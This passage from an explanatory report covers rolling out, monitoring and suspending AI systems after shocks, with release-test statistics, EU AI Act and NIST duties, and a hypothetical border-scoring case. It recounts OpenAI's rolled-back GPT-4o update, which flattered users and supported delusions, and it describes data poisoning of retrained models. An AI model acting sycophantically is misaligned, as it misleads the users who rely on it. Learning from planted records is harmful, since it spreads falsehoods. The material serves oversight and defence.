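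The required number of cases depends on how small a difference the operator wants to detect. A common formula for two groups of equal size is

cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The number 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when none exists to 5%. The number 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For a rise from 5% to 7%,

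7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,200

A system with 100 cases a day can put 50 in each group, so the test takes 44 days. A more cautious operator who gives the new version only 10 cases a day needs 138 days. The next table assumes that the old version's error rate is 5%.

| New version's error rate | Cases per group, equal split | Days if it handles half of all cases | Days if it handles a tenth |
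|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2,200 | 44 | 138 |
| 10% | 430 | 9 | 30 |
| 15% | 140 | 3 | 10 |
| 25% | 46 | 1 | 4 |

These figures leave out the time until the outcomes are known. If that takes 14 days, the 44-day test takes 58.

A small hospital therefore needs more than a week to rule out a modest decline in the model's performance, however carefully it releases the model. It can still detect a severe failure quickly, and it can detect smaller declines sooner by pooling results with other hospitals that use the same version. With ten similar hospitals, the wait would fall from 44 days to between four and five, though the average could hide a problem at one of them.

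### Set limits for rollback and record the version

The operator should decide before the release which results will trigger a rollback, because people who have worked on the new version for weeks may be tempted to explain away the first bad results.

For example, the operator could roll back if the new version makes seven or more errors in its first 50 cases. A version with a 5% error rate would trigger a rollback only about 1% of the time, and one with a 20% error rate would trigger it about 90% of the time. At a 7% error rate, the chance is only 6%, so the rule catches serious failures but usually misses modest ones.

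A limit that works for one day can be too strict when applied every day. If the operator applied the same rule to each day's 50 cases for 44 days, a version no worse than the old one would have a 41% chance of being rolled back. The operator could use the rule for the first few days and then switch to a method designed for repeated checks, such as prediction-powered monitoring.

During a staged release, two people with the same readings may get different results on the same day. The operator therefore has to record the model version, threshold, inputs and time for every decision. Without this record, nobody can compare the versions' error rates or find the patients assessed by a faulty version. Staff also need to see which version produced a score, because the same score can mean different things in different versions. Scores from Epic's second sepsis model similarly meant different things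 in different hospitals.

The FDA asks companies how they will show users the model's version, and whether they will run earlier patients' data through an updated model. If the new model finds a serious illness that the old one missed, the hospital may need to contact the patient.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI rolled back

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a test of a new version could quickly gather enough cases. OpenAI still released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and VentureBeat (2025) mentions widespread reports that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas.

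OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates.

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded that the model was misbehaving and changed its standing instructions late at night |
| Monday 28 | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. This is why the FDA's impact assessment covers the effects of planned changes both individually and together.

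OpenAI had tested the update on stored questions and then with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But none of its checks before release tested for sycophancy. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped train the update. A model that has learned to please people will probably do well in a trial based on their approval, and adding more users would not have fixed that.

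Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because its quantitative results were good, and later called this "the wrong call". It promised that behaviour problems could block a release even if they were hard to measure, and that it would add a trial phase for volunteers to give direct feedback.

The update also reached all users quickly, within about a day, and the problem became clear to OpenAI two days later. If the company had held the release at 1% of users for a week, roughly five million people could have used the new version while OpenAI read their complaints. That might have revealed the flattery, but only if someone had given the complaints more weight than the ratings.

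OpenAI's response worked better than its tests. Changing the model's standing instructions was a quick partial repair, which OpenAI says reduced much of the harm before the rollback began. The company could also return to an earlier version, which still worked because conditions had not changed. An operator who retrains after an attack may not have an earlier version that still works.

### Speed and testing after an attack

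Testing a retrained model after an attack delays its release, and the old model causes more errors in the meantime. In the earlier example, the old model makes errors in 20% of affected cases and the retrained one in 8%. With 100 affected cases a day, each day of delay means 12 extra errors. Waiting 44 days would mean 528 extra errors, and the emergency might be over by then.

But the operator can make this decision with a shorter test than the 44-day one, which is designed to detect a rise from 5% to 7%. After the attack, the operator only needs to check whether the new model is better than one that is failing badly. A successful repair would then be a large improvement, which takes fewer cases to detect. By the same formula, detecting an improvement from 20% to 8% takes about 130 cases per group, or less than three days.

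The operator can divide the rest of the work by how long it takes. Tests on stored cases from before the attack need no new outcomes, so they can finish within hours. A brief shadow run can check that the software works. A staged release with a limit on serious failures can begin while the longer comparison continues. If the fallback makes errors in only 10% of affected cases, the operator has much less reason to hurry, because each day of delay then causes two extra errors instead of 12.

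Slow outcomes can undo this advantage. If a model predicts deaths within two weeks, even a three-day test takes 17 days, because the outcomes of the last predictions aren't known until two weeks after they are made. An operator who can't wait that long should give the new model a task in which people can see and correct its mistakes, such as suggesting which cases staff should check first.

### Errors and planted data

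The first data after an attack are also the least reliable. The first caller at London Bridge reported a road collision, and a record based on that call would be mislabeled until someone corrected it. Wrong labels also make it harder to detect whether a model has improved. If 10% of labels in a yes-or-no task are wrong at random, an error rate of 8% is measured as about 16%, and one of 20% as 26%. The measured improvement shrinks from 12 percentage points to about 10, so the operator needs more cases to detect it.

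Some of the material may be deliberately false, and adding it to training data is called data poisoning. For example, a chatbot retrained on web pages from the week of the Bondi Beach attack could have learned the invented hero's name. Retraining on data from a short, recent period increases the risk because the training set is smaller. Fifty planted records are 0.05% of a set of 100,000, but 5% of a set of 1,000.

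Ordinary tests may not reveal that a model has learned from false records. If the same records are also in the test data, the model scores better for having learned them. The FDA recommends that test data generally come from different sites than training data, which makes this overlap less likely. It also asks companies what prevents someone from maliciously adding or deleting data.

An operator in a hurry can record where each new case came from, remove duplicates and have staff check a random sample of labels. If 5% of the new records are false, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one, though staff may not recognise it. The operator can also train the model with and without a doubtful source and compare the results.

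## Who must stop a system, and who has the authority

Uber, United Airlines and Michigan's hospital all suspended their systems by choice. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require organisations to suspend certain AI systems if they have reason to think that using them may be dangerous. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers similar advice, but following it is voluntary. Neither the law nor the advice will help much if the only person with the authority to stop a system is unavailable when an attack happens.

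### Duties under the EU AI Act

The Act bans some uses of AI and allows "high-risk" systems if they meet certain requirements. It divides most of the duties between the provider, which develops the system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If a hospital buys a sepsis alert, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online copy of the Act, requires providers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can override its output or decide not to use it in a particular situation. Providers must also include a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. For example, if an airport's gates open only when a model returns a score, switching off the model must not leave passengers locked in.

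Deployers must decide who can stop a system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system. If a deployer has reason to think that normal use may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for such systems) "without undue delay".

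This threshold is fairly low, because the deployer doesn't need proof of harm. Article 14 gives overseers the means to stop a system even earlier, but their employer decides how freely they may do so.

After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines serious incidents to include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

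If a provider has reason to think that its system breaks the Act's rules, the European Commission's *Article 20* requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately. Withdrawal stops further supply but doesn't affect systems that customers already have. After a shock, a provider that knows its system presents a risk must investigate the cause and inform the authorities, even if it argues that the system still meets the rules and only the world has changed. The European Commission's *Article 72* also requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime.

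### Dates and scope

In 2026 the EU postponed these duties. The date for stand-alone systems, including AI for law enforcement and critical infrastructure, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. The date for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Article 72 and the rules on reassessing a changed system have little practical effect before these dates because they depend on the same definition of high-risk systems.

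Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made these changes, the Act will cover a system already in use on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private operator could therefore have a reason not to redesign an old system after a shock, because a significant redesign would bring new duties.

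| System | Do the duties apply? |
|---|---|
| Scoring travellers for security risk at a border | Yes, from December 2027 |
| The same scoring, used exclusively for national security | No |
| AI in medical devices | Generally yes, from August 2028 |
| A system that prevents dangerous pressure in a gas network | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Software that only makes the gas network cheaper to run | No, unless its failure would endanger people |
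| AI in aircraft | Mostly no, because the EU regulates it through aviation law |
| Airline seat forecasts and ride prices | No |

The word "exclusively" matters after an attack. If a border agency uses a model for routine checks and a security service uses the same model to look for accomplices, the Act still covers the routine checks. Other borderline cases are less certain. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

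### NIST's voluntary guidance

NIST's *AI RMF Playbook*, which accompanies the institute's framework for managing AI risks, warns that unclear responsibilities and chains of command make risk management less effective. Organisations can choose which of the playbook's suggestions to adopt.

In *Manage*, its section on responding to risks, NIST asks organisations to assign responsibility for bypassing or deactivating a system that does not perform as intended. Reasons to do so include a risk that exceeds the organisation's limit and a danger that nobody can reduce in time. NIST recommends setting these limits in advance and regularly reviewing plans for backup systems. After a shutdown, the organisation should preserve evidence and look for the cause. It should also have criteria for putting an updated system back into use.

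This is more practical than Articles 14 and 26, which do not describe what staff should do while a system is off. But the playbook creates no legal duty to stop a system. US organisations may have that duty under other rules, such as the FDA's for medical devices. NIST is revising the framework and plans to update the playbook afterwards.

### A border agency on the morning after an attack

Suppose in 2028 a border agency in the EU buys a model that scores arriving air passengers for security risk. About 20,000 people arrive each day, including 20 whom officers would want to stop, for example because they have forged documents. The model normally flags 200 passengers a day, including 8 of those 20, and officers can interview up to 300.

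One evening, attackers bomb a railway station and airlines cancel many flights. The next day, 2,000 passengers arrive with last-minute tickets. The model had learned to treat such tickets as a warning sign, so it flags 700 of these passengers in addition to the usual 200.

By 8 a.m., two hours into the shift, the model has flagged 75 people instead of about 17. Officers have interviewed 25 of them and found that 20 had simply rebooked after a cancellation. The agency may never find out how many dangerous passengers the model has missed, but the staff know why it is flagging more people and that most of the extra flags are meaningless.

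Officers can interview only a third of the flagged passengers, so some people they would normally stop will get through, and innocent passengers may wait for hours under suspicion. This gives the agency reason to consider that the model may present a risk to safety and fundamental rights, which is enough evidence to act.

An officer at a desk should be able to disregard a single score. The duty officer should be able to suspend the scores for the rest of the shift without asking anyone, and the director should confirm or lift the suspension by the evening. The Act leaves these arrangements to the agency.

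The agency then has to inform the vendor and the market surveillance authority. If the agency counts as a law enforcement authority, which is likely because it helps prevent threats to public security, it can leave out sensitive operational data. This protects the investigation but makes it harder for the vendor to find the fault.

| Question | EU AI Act | NIST playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Who may stop the model? | Overseers to whom the agency has given authority | Whoever the agency has made responsible |
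| On what evidence? | Reason to consider that normal use may present a risk | A risk above the agency's own limit, among other reasons |
| Who must be told? | The vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority | Nobody, though NIST suggests sharing information about errors with users and similar organisations |
| What do staff do instead? | Articles 14 and 26 do not specify | Use the backup the agency has planned |

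The duty officer has three main options. The calculation assumes that the rebooked passengers include none of the 20 people officers want to stop, and that the model works as before for everyone else.

| Option | Wanted people found | Rebooked passengers interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model running and interview 300 of the 900 flagged passengers | 2.7 | 233 |
| Suspend it fully and choose 300 passengers at random | 0.3 | 30 |
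| Ignore scores for rebooked passengers, interview the other 200 flagged and choose 100 more at random | 8 | 10 |

Partial suspension is best here, if airlines can quickly identify the rebooked passengers. Even if the remaining scores were worthless, interviewing those 200 people would find about as many wanted people as interviewing 200 chosen at random. But Article 26 requires the deployer to "suspend the use of that system" and does not mention partial suspension. The agency could argue that the part it still uses presents no risk, though a regulator might disagree.

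During the suspension, officers would still compare passports with lists of wanted people, which doesn't require the model, and look for people who match investigators' descriptions of possible accomplices. The model could keep scoring the rebooked passengers without showing officers the results, as Michigan's hospital apparently did with its sepsis scores. The vendor could later check the passengers' scores against the random interviews.

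### When the vendor retrains the model

Once flights are back to normal, the agency can start using all the scores again. The model needs no new assessment if the vendor has not changed it. If the vendor has retrained it and the change is a "substantial modification", the European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

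For systems that keep learning in use, the Act does not require a new assessment for changes the provider determined and documented in advance. The FDA's change control plans work similarly. The vendor could therefore plan to retrain the border model on recent travel data. Using the model to look for accomplices would change its purpose and require a new assessment.

If a border model does not identify people biometrically, its vendor carries out the assessment without an outside body. This should be faster in an emergency, but it gives the agency less independent evidence that the new version works.

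### Why a system may stay on

The duty officer's authority to stop the model has little practical effect if it runs on the vendor's servers and passengers can't leave the hall without a score. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H*, part of a US framework for assessing AI in criminal justice, advises agencies to negotiate monitoring duties into their contracts. Its reasons for a full reassessment include worse performance and changes in the law but not an outside shock, so an agency should add that. The contract should also give the agency its own off switch and a phone number that someone at the vendor answers at night.

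There may be nobody on duty who has the authority to stop the system. In the border example, every hour of delay adds about 29 people to the list of flagged passengers. The agency can avoid this delay by giving the authority to a role that someone always fills, such as the duty officer. Uber made a similar change in 2018, when it moved decisions about price caps to a centre staffed around the clock.

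Officers who have relied on scores for years may also have lost practice at choosing whom to question. After a full suspension, they would have to choose about nine times better than chance to match the overloaded model. They also can't review every passenger by hand. At two minutes each, 20,000 passengers would take 667 hours, or 83 eight-hour shifts. Continental's staff had the same problem when they tried to rebuild the airline's schedule by hand in 2001.

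The agency could practise by working one shift a month without scores. Officers would probably miss two or three people the model would have flagged, but the agency would learn whether its fallback works before having to rely on it.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is no evidence that human oversight works. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports a milder concern that people don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because they can't always see how a model reached its result. This is a good reason not to rely on officers to catch bad scores one at a time, but a weaker objection to suspension, because the duty officer makes one decision about the whole model and knows that airlines have cancelled flights, which the model does not take into account.

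Managers may also fear being blamed for suspending a model. If an accomplice gets through while it is off, investigators will ask why the manager suspended it, but if it was left on and gave the accomplice a low score, people will probably blame the software. NIST's advice to review every shutdown could make managers more reluctant to suspend a model if the agency never reviews its decisions to keep one running. The agency should review both kinds of decision and protect staff who followed the written rule, even when the result was bad.

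### How low should the bar be?

The main argument for stopping a system early is that a suspension, unlike some harm, is easy to reverse. At the border, there may also never be proof of harm. If managers are reluctant to stop a system because they fear blame, a low formal threshold for stopping it helps correct for that.

But shutting down a system needlessly can also cause deaths or weaken security. On an ordinary day, suspending the border model and choosing passengers at random would let through nearly eight people whom officers would otherwise have stopped. Michigan's pause may have delayed sepsis treatment for a few patients a week. Attackers could also exploit a predictable rule. If they know the agency switches off its model after every attack, they could carry out a small attack, or even falsely report one, to get an accomplice across the border.

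The requirements for stopping a system should therefore depend on how much the agency stops and for how long. The duty officer should be able to withdraw scores for one group for up to 12 hours on evidence like that morning's interviews. Before suspending the model for everyone or for longer, the director should compare the expected harm from running it with that from using the fallback. The agency should avoid publishing the exact conditions for either decision. The duty officer should still be able to stop the whole model at once if it is putting people in immediate danger.
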